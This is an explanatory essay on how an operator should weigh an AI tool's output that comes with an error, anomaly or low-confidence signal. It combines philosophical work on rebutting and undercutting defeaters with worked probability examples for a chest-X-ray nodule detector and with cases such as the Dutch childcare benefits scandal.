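# How Much to Trust an AI Tool's Output When the Tool Reports a Fault or Low Confidence

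## What does it mean for an AI tool to report its own fault?

AI tools often return an answer with a *fault signal*, which is any sign that the answer may be wrong or that the system behind it may be faulty. The signal can be an error code, a warning about the input, a low confidence score or a fixed disclaimer. The *operator* is the person who receives the tool's output and decides what to do with it, and who must judge how far to believe an output that comes with a fault signal. Philosophers have a theory of how one piece of information can weaken the support that another provides, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much support is lost. Experiments are needed to find out how informative fault signals are in practice and how people respond to them.

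Consider a tool that analyses chest scans for lung nodules, small round spots that are mostly harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Before looking at the tool's reading, the operator puts the chance of a nodule at 30%. The tool then returns "nodule present" along with a fault signal. The 30% is invented, but similar tools exist. A form from the FDA, the US medical regulator, describes one called qXR-LN as software that marks suspected nodules of 6 to 30 mm on adults' frontal chest X-rays, for a physician to use as a second reader.

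What the operator should make of the signal depends, to begin with, on what the signal is about.

### Four kinds of fault signal

A *hard error* means that a step did not complete. The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) has a long table of these errors for Annalise Enterprise, a commercial product that lists suspected findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. Codes 009 to 011 stand for an unexpected error during analysis, and the only remedy is to call IT support and quote the code. Codes 029 and 030 mean only that the analysis has not finished yet, so the user should wait a moment and open the study again.

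A hard error usually leaves no output to trust or doubt, but sometimes a tool returns something anyway. One version of the Annalise product sends only the first result it completes, so if more X-rays of the same patient arrive late, the clinician sees findings based on only some of the images. AI agents, which are language models that call other programs to complete tasks, also encounter hard errors. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting these models to outside tools. The protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which arrive inside an otherwise successful result marked `isError: true`, from protocol errors, which never reach the model. A proposed change to the protocol's specification lists failures of outside services, invalid inputs and violations of business rules as tool errors.

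An *anomaly warning* means that the input, or some value inside the system, lies outside the range the designers expected. Annalise displays code 007 or 008, and does not process the study, when the study does not seem to be a chest X-ray or brain CT, or lacks a usable view. A separate AI feature makes that judgement, and the manufacturer acknowledges in the guide that on rare occasions it will fail to recognise a genuine chest X-ray, causing a *false alarm*, a fault signal without a fault. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for safety checks over the whole life of a radiology tool, similarly recommends withholding a result from clinicians and alerting the manufacturer when the result fails a check. In the chest-scan example, by contrast, the flagged reading stays on the screen, so the operator has to decide what to do with it.

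*Low confidence* concerns one answer. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) defines AI confidence as a system's confidence in its own outcome, and distinguishes it from model performance, meaning accuracy and similar measures. For the confidence display in Annalise, the model gives each possible finding a score, compares the score with a threshold, and adds an interval of fixed width on either side of the score. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the guide classes the finding as higher confidence and "most likely present". If the lower end falls below the threshold, the finding is lower confidence and "may be present".

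If, to use invented figures, the threshold is 0.50 and the interval extends 0.10 each way, a score of 0.65 gives a higher-confidence finding and a score of 0.56 a lower-confidence one. Because the width is fixed, the label adds no information beyond the distance between score and threshold. Hospitals can also have the threshold adjusted. At a threshold of 0.40, the same score of 0.56 becomes a higher-confidence finding, though the scan hasn't changed. *Introduction to CXR* (2026), a newer guide to the chest X-ray product, confirms that a finding must meet the threshold to appear in the viewer. A score of 0.49 against the original threshold therefore produces no finding and no indication that its absence is doubtful.

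A *standing notice* is about the tool in general. ChatGPT and Gemini carry a generic disclaimer of the "AI can make mistakes" type, which *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used as the baseline in an experiment on health information. Such a notice may change how people regard the tool, but it doesn't help an operator tell right outputs from wrong ones, because its wording is the same for both.

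"The tool reports its own fault" is therefore a loose description, because the part that produces the signal, the *monitor*, is often not the part that produced the output and may not belong to the same product. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor for commercial tools whose inner workings the hospital cannot inspect. The monitor works from outside the tool, is modeled on several experts reviewing the same case, and rates how much confidence each prediction deserves. The researchers tested it on 2,919 studies with a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Such a monitor has its own error rate, which includes both false alarms and *missed faults* (faults that produce no signal).

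### What there is to doubt

An operator who sees a fault signal beside "nodule present" cannot tell from the signal alone what to doubt. It could be only the reading of this scan. It could be the nodule detector, which will also process the next patient's scan. Or it could be the whole system, including the software that routes the images, the input check, the display and the monitor itself.

Annalise's feedback screen separates some of these, with different buttons for rejecting a finding, marking its location on the image as wrong, and flagging the whole study as invalid. The same guide also describes a fault that doesn't involve the image analysis. When a clinician has several studies open in different windows, the displayed findings can change unexpectedly because the viewer follows whichever window is selected. The findings may then be correct but belong to a different patient. This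 is presumably one reason the guide has clinicians compare the patient ID and accession number with those of the open study before they review anything.

In 1988 the same confusion led the warship USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) recounts how the ship's system first correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The second identification was military because the operator had forgotten to reset the system's range, and it had picked up a stationary plane at a nearby Iranian base. The onboard systems did not malfunction. A warning that nobody had reset the range would have given the crew no evidence about what kind of aircraft was approaching, but it would have removed their reason to apply the "military" identification to that aircraft. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens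 the justification for a belief a *defeater*, and a fault signal may be one.

When an AI tool reports a fault, people do not automatically limit their doubt to the affected part. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust follows the abilities of particular functions and modes. When specificity is low, trust reflects the system as a whole, so a fault in the display would reduce it about as much as a fault in the nodule detector. They also distinguish trust that follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do from trust that follows only the long-run average. A fault signal about a single scan is useful mainly to someone whose trust can change that quickly.

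### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust and reliance are different, and a fault signal can affect one without the other. Lee and See define trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. In the scheme they adopt, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to engage it. People also use systems they know to be flawed because they have been given no alternative, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out. In the chest-scan example, trust is the operator's general attitude to the tool after months of use, while reliance is the decision to order a follow-up scan for this patient because of this reading.

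*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. For the chest scan, over-reliance means following up a nodule that does not exist, and under-reliance means dismissing a real one.

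*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, or to rely on it instead of looking for evidence. This over-reliance can lead an operator to act on a wrong output or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. A fault the tool misses is therefore more dangerous than it would be if the operator kept looking for problems.

An operator who over-relies on a tool once has not necessarily reasoned badly. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss the view that people should act only on what they know, and give the example of someone who walks to the fridge for milk bought yesterday, unaware that a thief has taken it. On that view the person has broken the rule, since nobody can know something false, but has done nothing irrational. An operator who accepts a wrong reading from a generally reliable tool, with no sign of trouble, is in much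 the same position. A fault signal changes this. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that a user who wilfully ignores conflicting information has gone wrong even on the more lenient view, held by some philosophers, that justified belief is enough for action.

### Why the signal may be the only clue

Often the operator has little other evidence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user *epistemically dependent* on a system when the user has difficulty independently verifying its outputs. This dependence comes in degrees, and time pressure can create it even when the evidence is available in principle. Recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores job interviews, could watch the recordings, but they rarely have the time, so they rely on the score.

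An operator can learn a tool's overall reliability from experience, at least where feedback on past decisions exists, but this offers little help in deciding whether a particular output is wrong. Understanding how the tool works is not enough either. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between two answers. A user can understand this algorithm completely and still be unable to tell whether its answer is right, because they lack information from outside the algorithm.

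A radiologist seems better placed than a recruiter to check an AI tool's output, because the radiologist can look at the scan. In the British health service, the professional who reviews the X-ray makes the final reporting decision, according to *The diagnostic tests* by NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the service. The Annalise guide also requires clinicians to review the tool's findings alongside the original images. But a tool used as a second reader is most useful when it marks something the radiologist did not see. In those cases, the radiologist's own look at the image is a weak check, so the radiologist again depends on the tool.

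An operator with independent knowledge can recognize a false alarm even when the system reports no fault. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles at its highest level of certainty. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to report the alert, had about 25 minutes before a strike, and ground radar could not yet have confirmed or refuted the alert. After five minutes he judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov had a reason to doubt it that did not come from the system, and an epistemically dependent operator would have had none.

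Without such a reason or a fault signal, an error can pass as a normal result. This is a *silent failure*, and image classifiers are prone to it. *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* (2025) notes that a model will still return a prediction when the X-ray equipment has changed or the patient has a different but related disease. The model may even give the right answer with high confidence while relying on text in the image instead of the lungs. In 2023, *RAISE* said that confidence estimates and similar safeguards on outputs were seldom in place, and in 2025 the work on the bleeding-detection monitor still described radiology tools as commonly unmonitored. The absence of a fault signal therefore offers little reassurance unless the operator knows that a monitor is running and what it can detect.

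### Two simple rules

An operator who has no theory of fault signals will probably fall back on one of two rules. One is to *discard anything flagged*. For the chest scan, this means going back to 30%, as though the tool had never run, rather than concluding that there is no nodule. The rule protects against over-reliance on flagged outputs and requires no judgement about what the signal means. It also causes under-reliance, because the operator loses a reading that may have been right whenever the signal is a false alarm or concerns something with no bearing on the reading. An operator who applied the rule to standing notices would discard everything.

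The other rule is to *ignore the flag if the answer looks right*. That is sensible enough when the operator can see the nodule in the image. When the operator can't, an answer tends to look right if it fits what they already expected. At 30%, the operator leans towards no nodule, so they would accept a flagged "no nodule" but not a flagged "nodule present". Their earlier opinion then decides the case, regardless of the reading or the fault signal.

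## Does a fault report count against the answer or only against the grounds for it?

An operator who discards every flagged reading assumes that a fault signal cancels the reading and changes nothing else. A more alarmed operator might treat "nodule present" from a faulty tool as a hint that there is no nodule. To choose between these responses, an operator needs to know whether the signal is evidence about the patient's lung or only about how reliably the reading reflects what is in the lung.

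### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock illustrates the difference with swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that not all swans are white. His testimony is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the conclusion is false. It needn't be conclusive, since ornithologists can be wrong. Next Simon, whom the listener considers very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater*. It removes the listener's reason to believe what Herbert said but gives no reason to think it false, since Herbert could still be right by accident.

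In the chest scan example, a detailed CT from the same week showing clear lungs would rebut "nodule present". A warning that the X-ray was too dark for the tool would undercut it, because the darkness of an image has nothing to do with whether the patient has a nodule. Most fault signals likewise concern the tool or its input rather than the patient's lungs.

A defeater can itself be defeated. Once Simon has spoken, the listener can set aside Herbert's testimony and again believe that all swans are white. Similarly, if the manufacturer confirms that a software bug has caused darkness warnings on properly exposed images, the operator can trust the reading as much as before the warning. Until then, a false alarm weakens the operator's justification as much as a genuine warning would, because the operator cannot tell the two apart.

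An unreported fault, unlike a reported one, doesn't reduce the operator's justification for believing the output. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* separates defeaters that are part of a person's own experience or beliefs, which reduce justification, from facts the person is unaware of, which stop a justified true belief from being knowledge. Suppose the tool returns "nodule present" for an image it cannot handle, no warning appears, and the patient happens to have a nodule. The operator's belief is well supported, but it is true only by luck. A fault signal makes the operator aware of the problem, so they can act on it.

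### How much support a fault removes

Pollock's theory sorts arguments into defeated and undefeated. An operator also needs to know how much support has gone, and for this Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use definitions that the philosopher Kotzen published in 2019. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient has a nodule, E the reading "nodule present", and D the fault signal. D is an *opposing* defeater, Kotzen's term for a rebutting one, when two conditions hold:

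p(H | E & D) < p(H | E)  and  p(H | D) < p(H)

The left-hand condition is that adding D to the reading makes a nodule less probable. The right-hand condition is that D makes a nodule less probable even without a reading. The operator can test the right-hand condition by asking whether the warning alone, before the tool returned anything, would have changed their estimate of 30%. A darkness warning would not have changed it, so it isn't a rebutting defeater.

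D is an *undercutting* defeater when E supports H less strongly once D belongs to the background knowledge, K. Several measures of support exist, and Kotzen prefers the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

support = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

The *likelihood ratio* inside the brackets is the probability of the reading "nodule present" for a patient with a nodule, divided by the probability of that reading for a patient without one. If the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the reading isn't evidence either way. If it is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the reading is evidence against a nodule.

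To turn this into a probability for the patient, the operator can use a formula that Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives for any instrument with two possible readings, P and not-P. Let p be the probability of P before the reading (the *prior*) and r the instrument's reliability, meaning the probability that its reading matches the truth. Then:

p(P | reads P) = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

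The term p·r is the probability that P is true and the instrument reads P, and (1 − p)(1 − r) is the probability that P is false and the instrument still reads P. For the chest scan, p is 0.3, so 300 of 1,000 such patients have a nodule and 700 do not.

| Reliability of the tool (r) | Correct "nodule present" readings | Wrong "nodule present" readings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a nodule after the reading |
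|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 285 | 35 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 210 | 210 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 350 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 560 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

At a reliability of 0.95, which the operator assumes when the tool is working properly, the reading raises the probability of a nodule from 30% to 89%. If a fault lowers reliability to 0.7, the reading raises the probability only to 50%, which is still well above 30%. If the fault makes the tool no better than chance, the probability stays at 30%.

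So an operator who gets a worthless reading should return to the prior, and has no reason to disbelieve in the nodule. Pryor (2013) gives an everyday example in *Problems for Credulism*. Ernie says a pet called Precious is a bird, which is a reason to think Precious can fly. Ursula then reveals that Ernie was only guessing. The listener should stop relying on Ernie, but has no reason to think Precious less likely to fly than before Ernie spoke.

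The alarmed operator is right only in the last row of the table. The probability of a nodule falls below 30% only if the fault makes the tool worse than chance, which requires some systematic reversal. For instance, a display bug that swapped the two labels on five of every six scans would turn a reliability of 0.95 into 0.2. Even then, the bug by itself is no evidence about the patient, since learning of it before the scan would leave the probability at 30%. The probability falls because "nodule present" is evidence of a clear lung when it comes from a tool that is usually wrong. Ordinary faults, such as noise, a poor image or an unfamiliar type of scanner, presumably lower reliability towards 0.5 and seldom below it.

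Discarding all flagged readings is right only when their reliability is 0.5. At 0.7, it leaves the operator 30% confident in a nodule when they should be 50% confident, and at 0.2, it leaves them three times as confident as they should be.

The formula assumes, as Schoenfield says explicitly, that the instrument is equally reliable whether P is true or false. Real faults often affect one case more than the other. Suppose dust on the X-ray detector leaves round specks on every image. The tool still marks 95% of real nodules, but now it also marks 70% of clear lungs. Among the 1,000 patients, it returns "nodule present" for 285 who have a nodule and 490 who do not, so that reading raises the chance of a nodule only from 30% to about 37%. When it returns "no nodule", it is wrong for 15 patients out of 225, or about 7%, compared with about 2% for a clean detector. The fault makes "nodule present"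 nearly worthless but leaves "no nodule" quite informative, and a single value of r would hide that difference. An operator who knows which way a fault pushes the readings should use separate reliability figures for patients with and without nodules.

These calculations also take it as settled that the fault is real, whereas a signal usually makes a fault only more or less probable.

### Signals that do both, and support that survives

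McGrath (2021) points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that one piece of information can rebut and undercut at once. For example, a monitor might check whether a classifier relies on text in the image by cropping the text out and running the classifier again. If the monitor reports that the reading has changed to "no nodule", the operator learns that the original reading depended on the text, which undercuts it. The new reading is also evidence that the lung has no nodule, which rebuts the original.

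If the original reading is now worthless, the operator returns to the prior of 30%. If the tool is 70% reliable on the cropped image, the new "no nodule" then lowers the chance of a nodule to about 16%, well below the prior, even though the tool was never worse than chance. The table's lesson therefore needs qualifying, because a fault signal can also count against the answer when it comes with contrary evidence of its own.

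The distinction matters just as much when the operator has other evidence of a nodule. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. An undercutting defeater affects only the step from one piece of evidence to the conclusion, while a rebutting defeater counts against every uncertain argument for that conclusion. Suppose the operator looked at the image before seeing the tool's result, thought there was a nodule, and judges such images correctly 70% of the time. That impression alone puts the chance of a nodule at 50%. A working tool that agrees raises it to 95%, provided the operator and the tool make their mistakes independently. If the tool then turns out to be worthless, the operator should go back to 50%, because the fault doesn't affect their own reading of the image. A CT scan showing no nodule would be a rebutting defeater, so it would weigh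 against both the argument from the tool's result and the argument from the operator's impression.

A radiologist can easily overestimate how independent their reading is of the tool's. A dark image can mislead them both. If the radiologist noticed the spot only because the tool had marked it, their reading also adds less separate support than they think.

McGrath discusses a milk taster who believes she judges milk by taste but in fact relies entirely on smell. She then receives a misleading report that she is having a smell hallucination. Sturgeon holds that her belief about the milk is still justified, since she doesn't think it rests on smell, and he concludes that undercutting requires a belief about what one's belief rests on. McGrath disagrees about cases where a person reasons from one claim to another, as an operator does in going from "the tool reads nodule" to "there is a nodule".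 In such cases, a reason to doubt the connection between the two claims is enough to undercut the belief. He thinks Sturgeon has a better case against Pollock where beliefs come directly from perception.

Suppose a radiologist is sure they spotted a nodule unaided, but the tool's mark drew their eye to it. They are much like the milk taster, and the fault signal will seem irrelevant to them. Philosophers can dispute whether the radiologist is still justified, but writing down one's own impression before looking at the tool's reading avoids the problem.

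### Building defeaters into the system

Operators can only use the defeaters they receive, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers build systems that look for defeaters and show them to the user. They borrow the procedure from engineering, where a *failure mode and effects analysis* lists the ways a product can fail, how likely and how serious each failure is, and what would prevent it. For AI outputs, they list five sources of error and suggest information that could expose each one.

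| Source of error | Information that could undercut the output | Information that could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | A low certainty estimate, or a map showing that the label "cat" depended mostly on pixels of grass | A separate sound detector that registers barking in the same video |
| Changed conditions since training | A notice that the input is unlike the training data | A new programme for job seekers with certain skills, which an older employability model does not take into account |
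| Missing features | None suggested | Facts supplied by the person affected, such as coding skills that a form about school degrees leaves out |
| Bias | None suggested | Evidence that the result would change if the person's race or gender did |
| Spurious correlation | Scientific evidence that the supposed link does not exist, as with facial features and criminality | None suggested |

The entry on bias doesn't clearly belong under rebuttal. If changing only an applicant's nationality changes the result, the operator has learned that the result depended on something irrelevant, which is undercutting by Kotzen's definition. The altered result may also be weak evidence in the applicant's favour, as with the rerun on the cropped X-ray. The classification matters because undercutting an accusation returns the operator to their prior probability that it is true, while rebutting it takes them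 below that.

Engineers already do a similar search in assurance cases, the structured arguments they use to show that a critical system is fit for use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares looking for defeaters in such an argument to looking for hazards in the system itself. It recommends measuring how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim and how strongly it supports the counterclaim. Weak support exposes an undercutting problem, and thinking about the counterclaim prompts a search for rebutting evidence. This is meant to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what fits one's existing view. The check applies to the argument for the system, whereas Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want users to see defeaters alongside individual outputs.

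They apply their proposal to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2011 the Dutch tax agency introduced a system for checking benefit applications before payment, and in 2013 it added an algorithm that scored each application for risk of fraud. The algorithm wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters. An official decided whether to investigate, but management deliberately gave the official as little information as possible. At that stage the official saw only whether the application was suspicious, with no reasons and no other source to compare it with. Officials who went on to investigate could see the full data, but they often viewed marked applicants very critically, and small errors in an application could lead to penalties.

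The agency decided in June 2019 to stop using dual nationality in its database queries. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the agency's use of it in the risk models had been unlawful and discriminatory, but the agency kept requesting the data afterward. The affair played an important part in the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think several kinds of information could have helped the official. A list of the features that weighed most in a suspicious result, together with an estimate of uncertainty, would have supplied undercutting defeaters, as would a log of feature combinations on which the algorithm had erred before. For a rebutting defeater, the system could have used what investigators knew about the fraud that prompted the scheme, in which criminals had Bulgarians register at fake Dutch addresses. An applicant who really had been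 registered at the stated address and had paid taxes for several years was probably not part of that fraud.

People working with the system also knew that the criminals had since moved to other regions and methods, but nobody updated the model. A message saying so would have undercut any result that relied heavily on Bulgarian nationality. The change could even have reversed what the distance between an applicant's home and the childcare provider indicated. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think fraudsters probably named providers close to home, though they could not verify this. A short distance would then have been a sign of fraud. If fraudsters had later switched to providers further away, a short distance would have become evidence of honesty, much as "nodule present" becomes evidence of a clear lung when a tool is usually wrong.

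These suggestions come with hindsight, and nobody tried them on the Dutch system, but they would have given the official some basis for disagreeing with it, which the official lacked. Designers must still decide how strong a defeater has to be before the system displays it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave that threshold open, noting only that it probably varies with the stakes. Officials also need time to consider each defeater and some way of weighing it against the original result, and they might make worse decisions with the extra information than without it. An official who treats a genuine address as proof of honesty, for example, will let some fraud through.

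They also worry about cases with only undercutting defeaters, where the official learns that the system is unreliable but has no positive evidence for any decision. The instrument formula partly resolves this. If the label "suspicious" is worthless, the official should return to the prior. When nothing else is known about the applicant, that prior is the rate of fraud among all applicants. If the rate is low, the official has no grounds for singling the applicant out. But the official needs to know the rate, and the system did not provide it.

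Spurious correlations are even harder to detect. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no readily available tool for this and can only recommend consulting the scientific literature before building the system. They also concede that a user who receives defeaters still depends on the system as a whole. The user can question the main algorithm but has to trust the monitor's information.

### Doubting an instrument and doubting one's own reasoning

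In all these cases, the operator uses their own reasoning to question the tool. Philosophers disagree sharply about what happens when that reasoning is itself in doubt. The usual example is a pilot, and Schoenfield adapts the philosopher Adam Elga's version.

A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts out 50% confident that she does. Her gauge readings strongly support one answer, but working out which one takes some reasoning. She reasons correctly and becomes confident that she has enough. Then ground control tells her that for the past several minutes she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that leaves pilots no better than chance at this kind of reasoning while everything seems normal to them. She never had hypoxia, but she has every reason to trust the message. Should she return to 50% confidence?

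The message is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled their evidence. The philosopher David Christensen, among others, says that she should go back. As Schoenfield reports his view, such evidence is a sign that the person's earlier reasoning fell short, so it calls for a change of belief even from someone who in fact reasoned perfectly. In later work, Christensen defended the view that what matters is whether the person judged the evidence reliably, not whether they judged it rationally. Schechter's *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief* lists higher-order defeaters as a third type, beside rebutters and undercutters.

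Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Roger White, Thomas Kelly and others deny that the pilot must return to 50%. The gauges show what they showed before, and the pilot drew the right conclusion from them. On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, a belief formed in a way that could not easily have gone wrong can remain knowledge after a warning like this. A pilot who carries on regardless is still open to criticism, but only for her habit of ignoring such warnings, which will leave her with less knowledge in the long run.

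Standard probability theory gives the opponents some support. Before takeoff, the pilot would not have thought that hypoxia affects how much fuel a given set of gauge readings indicates, so her probability of having enough fuel, given the readings, is high with or without hypoxia. If she updates in the usual way, she should ignore ground control. Someone who insists that she return to 50% has to accept some odd consequences, such as her expecting to be more accurate by following part of her evidence than all of it.

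An instrument does not raise this problem. Schoenfield's comparison case is a person who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance in these conditions. Before looking, this person would have agreed that the appearance of red means little if their vision is faulty. After they learn that it is, ordinary updating returns them to their earlier confidence that the wall is red, whether 40%, 50% or 80%. The operator can likewise agree in advance that "nodule present" means less if the tool is faulty.

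The obvious approach is to treat the pilot's reasoning as another instrument. She starts out 50% confident that the gauge readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. Her judgement that they do is the instrument's output, and it raises her confidence. When she learns of her hypoxia, she drops back to 50% without breaking any rule of probability.

Schoenfield argues that this reasoning fails if the pilot's doubt is about what it is rational to believe. To end at 50%, she must have started out 50% confident that the readings support having enough fuel. Defenders of Christensen's verdict also accept a principle that ties a person's confidence in a claim to their estimate of how strongly the evidence supports it. By that principle, the readings alone should have left her 50% confident that she had enough fuel. But the example stipulates that the readings strongly support one answer.

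If we give up the stipulation and hold that only the readings *together with* her judgement support confidence, a pilot who has thought this through knows that the readings alone support neither answer. She then can't sincerely judge that they support having enough fuel, so her judgement, the supposed instrument, gives her no output to rely on. The problem arises because rationality is both what the instrument measures and the rule for using its measurements.

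Schoenfield prefers to keep the instrument and redescribe the doubt. The pilot has immediate opinions, which she could give within seconds, and reflective opinions, which she would reach by thinking carefully. In forming her immediate opinions, she normally treats her reflective ones as expert advice, but she stops when she hears about the hypoxia. On this description, she is uncertain whether her reflection is reliable, rather than what rationality requires. Schoenfield calls this only a sketch, and it doesn't establish the stronger claim that a perfectly rational person would also have to give way.

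The operator with the flagged scan has an easier problem than the pilot. The fault signal is higher-order evidence for the tool, because it concerns how well the tool handled the image, but for the operator it is an ordinary undercutting defeater, like news that a thermometer is broken. The operator can therefore apply the instrument formula without settling the dispute about the pilot. The operator comes closer to the pilot's position when their own judgement is in question, for example when they have read the scan at the end of a night shift and a colleague tells them that they have been missing things. Even then, their record on similar scans gives them a value of r for themselves to put into the same formula.

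## Can a faulty system be believed when it says it is faulty?

The instrument formula calculates how much a reading is worth to an operator who knows how reliable the tool is. An operator who sees a fault signal no longer knows this, and the signal comes from the system under suspicion. There seems to be no reason to believe the signal, though an operator would be reckless to ignore error messages on those grounds. If the system is broken, apparently nothing it produces deserves trust, including the report that it is broken, and if it is sound, the report is false.

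People who doubt their own judgement face a similar difficulty. Doubting someone else's competence isn't odd, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, people who doubt their own risk incoherence because they have to use the judgement they are doubting. The entry takes an extreme case from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, the *anti-expert* about a claim, who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. A colleague can sensibly call a weather forecaster an anti-expert about tomorrow's rain, but the forecaster can't consistently agree. If she believes that it will rain, and knows that she believes it, then counting herself an anti-expert commits her to thinking that it will not rain.

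Milder self-doubt causes the same problem. Suppose she is more than 99% confident of rain and knows it. She cannot also think there is a 5% chance that she is this confident and wrong, because that would mean a 5% chance of no rain, and she puts that chance below 1%.

The operator of a scan tool is in the same position as the colleague. The tool is not in the forecaster's position as long as separate parts produce the reading and the fault signal. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who says that there is a cat in the distance and that they are severely near-sighted. A listener can accept the second statement and discount the first, because the speaker presumably learned about their eyesight from an optician, not from looking into the distance. A language model that comments on its own answer is a harder case, because the same network produces the answer and the comment.

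A report is evidence of a fault if it is more likely to appear when there is a fault than when there isn't. The general condition of the system matters only if it affects that difference in likelihood. The mistake in the argument against believing fault reports is to treat "broken" as a single condition that makes all of a system's output unreliable. If a caller says "the line is breaking up" and the listener catches only every other word, the missing words make the report more credible, even though it came over the faulty line. A system that is working perfectly may display "AI can make mistakes" beside every answer, which is true but doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

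### What a signal is worth for the chest scan

Suppose that faults affect 2% of the scans the tool reads. The monitor detects 90% of those faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound scans. In 10,000 scans, the operator can expect these numbers:

| | Fault signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty scans | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound scans | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All scans | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

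Of the 670 scans with a signal, 180 are faulty, so a signal raises the chance of a fault from 2% to 27%. The absence of a signal lowers it to 0.2%, since only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged scans are faulty. A faulty scan is 18 times as likely as a sound one to produce a signal (0.90 divided by 0.05), so a signal is strong evidence of a fault. Most signals are still false alarms, because there are 49 sound scans for every faulty one.

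To work out the chance of a nodule from the chance of a fault, the operator needs to know how faults affect the readings. We assume that the tool is no better than chance (r = 0.5) when it has a fault and that its reliability is otherwise 0.95. As before, 30% of the patients have a nodule.

The 180 flagged scans that are faulty then produce 90 readings of "nodule present", of which 27 are correct. The 490 flagged scans that are sound produce about 157 such readings, of which about 140 are correct. In total, about 167 of the 247 flagged "nodule present" readings are correct, or about 68%. An operator who discards the flagged reading leaves the estimated chance of a nodule at 30%, and one who ignores the flag raises it to 89%, both far from 68%.

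A reading of "nodule present" raises the chance that the tool is faulty from 27% to about 36%, because a tool at chance returns that reading for half of all patients and a sound one for only 32%. An operator who ignores this increase might use the original 27% to average the 30% chance of a nodule if the tool is faulty with the 89% chance if it is sound, and get the wrong answer of 73%.

When a "no nodule" result is flagged, there is an 8% chance of a nodule, compared with about 2% when it is not flagged. For a possible cancer, that difference could matter more than the drop from 89% to 68%.

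The monitor's silence changes the chance of a nodule much less than a fault report does. With no monitor, "nodule present" would put that chance at 87%, because 2% of scans would be faulty without anyone knowing. A silent monitor raises it to 89%. The increase is small because the risk of a fault was already low, even though silence reduces that risk by nine-tenths.

The same monitor can be much more or less useful in another setting. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner whose images the tool handles badly, so that 30% of scans are faulty. When the monitor signals a fault, the chance that there is one is now 89%, and a flagged "nodule present" raises the chance of a nodule only from 30% to 35%. This hospital would lose very little by discarding flagged readings. An operator therefore needs to know the monitor's error rates and also the rate of faults in their own setting, which a manufacturer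 may not know.

The 68% also depends on assumptions of independence:

- Faults are equally common in patients with and without nodules.
- Once it is settled whether a scan is faulty, the signal carries no further information about the patient or about whether the reading is correct.

The second assumption will often be false. A monitor that responds to faint or ambiguous images will give false alarms mostly on scans that are hard to read, where even a sound tool makes more mistakes. If the tool were right on only 80% of the scans that set off false alarms, the 68% would fall to 52%. A hospital could check this by comparing the tool's accuracy on flagged and unflagged scans, without having to decide which flags were false alarms.

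A monitor can miss many faults and still be worth believing when it reports one. Suppose a monitor detects only 40% of faults but gives false alarms on just 0.5% of sound scans. When it signals, the chance of a fault is 62%, more than twice the figure for the original monitor, although most people would call it the worse of the two. When it stays silent, the chance of a fault is 1.2%, compared with 0.2% for the original. An operator who asks only whether the monitor is "reliable" will miss these differences.

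### How monitors detect faults

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard engineering terms. A *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is an incorrect value inside the system, and a *failure* is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. Monitors mostly look for errors, so that the system can correct or discard a bad value before it causes a failure.

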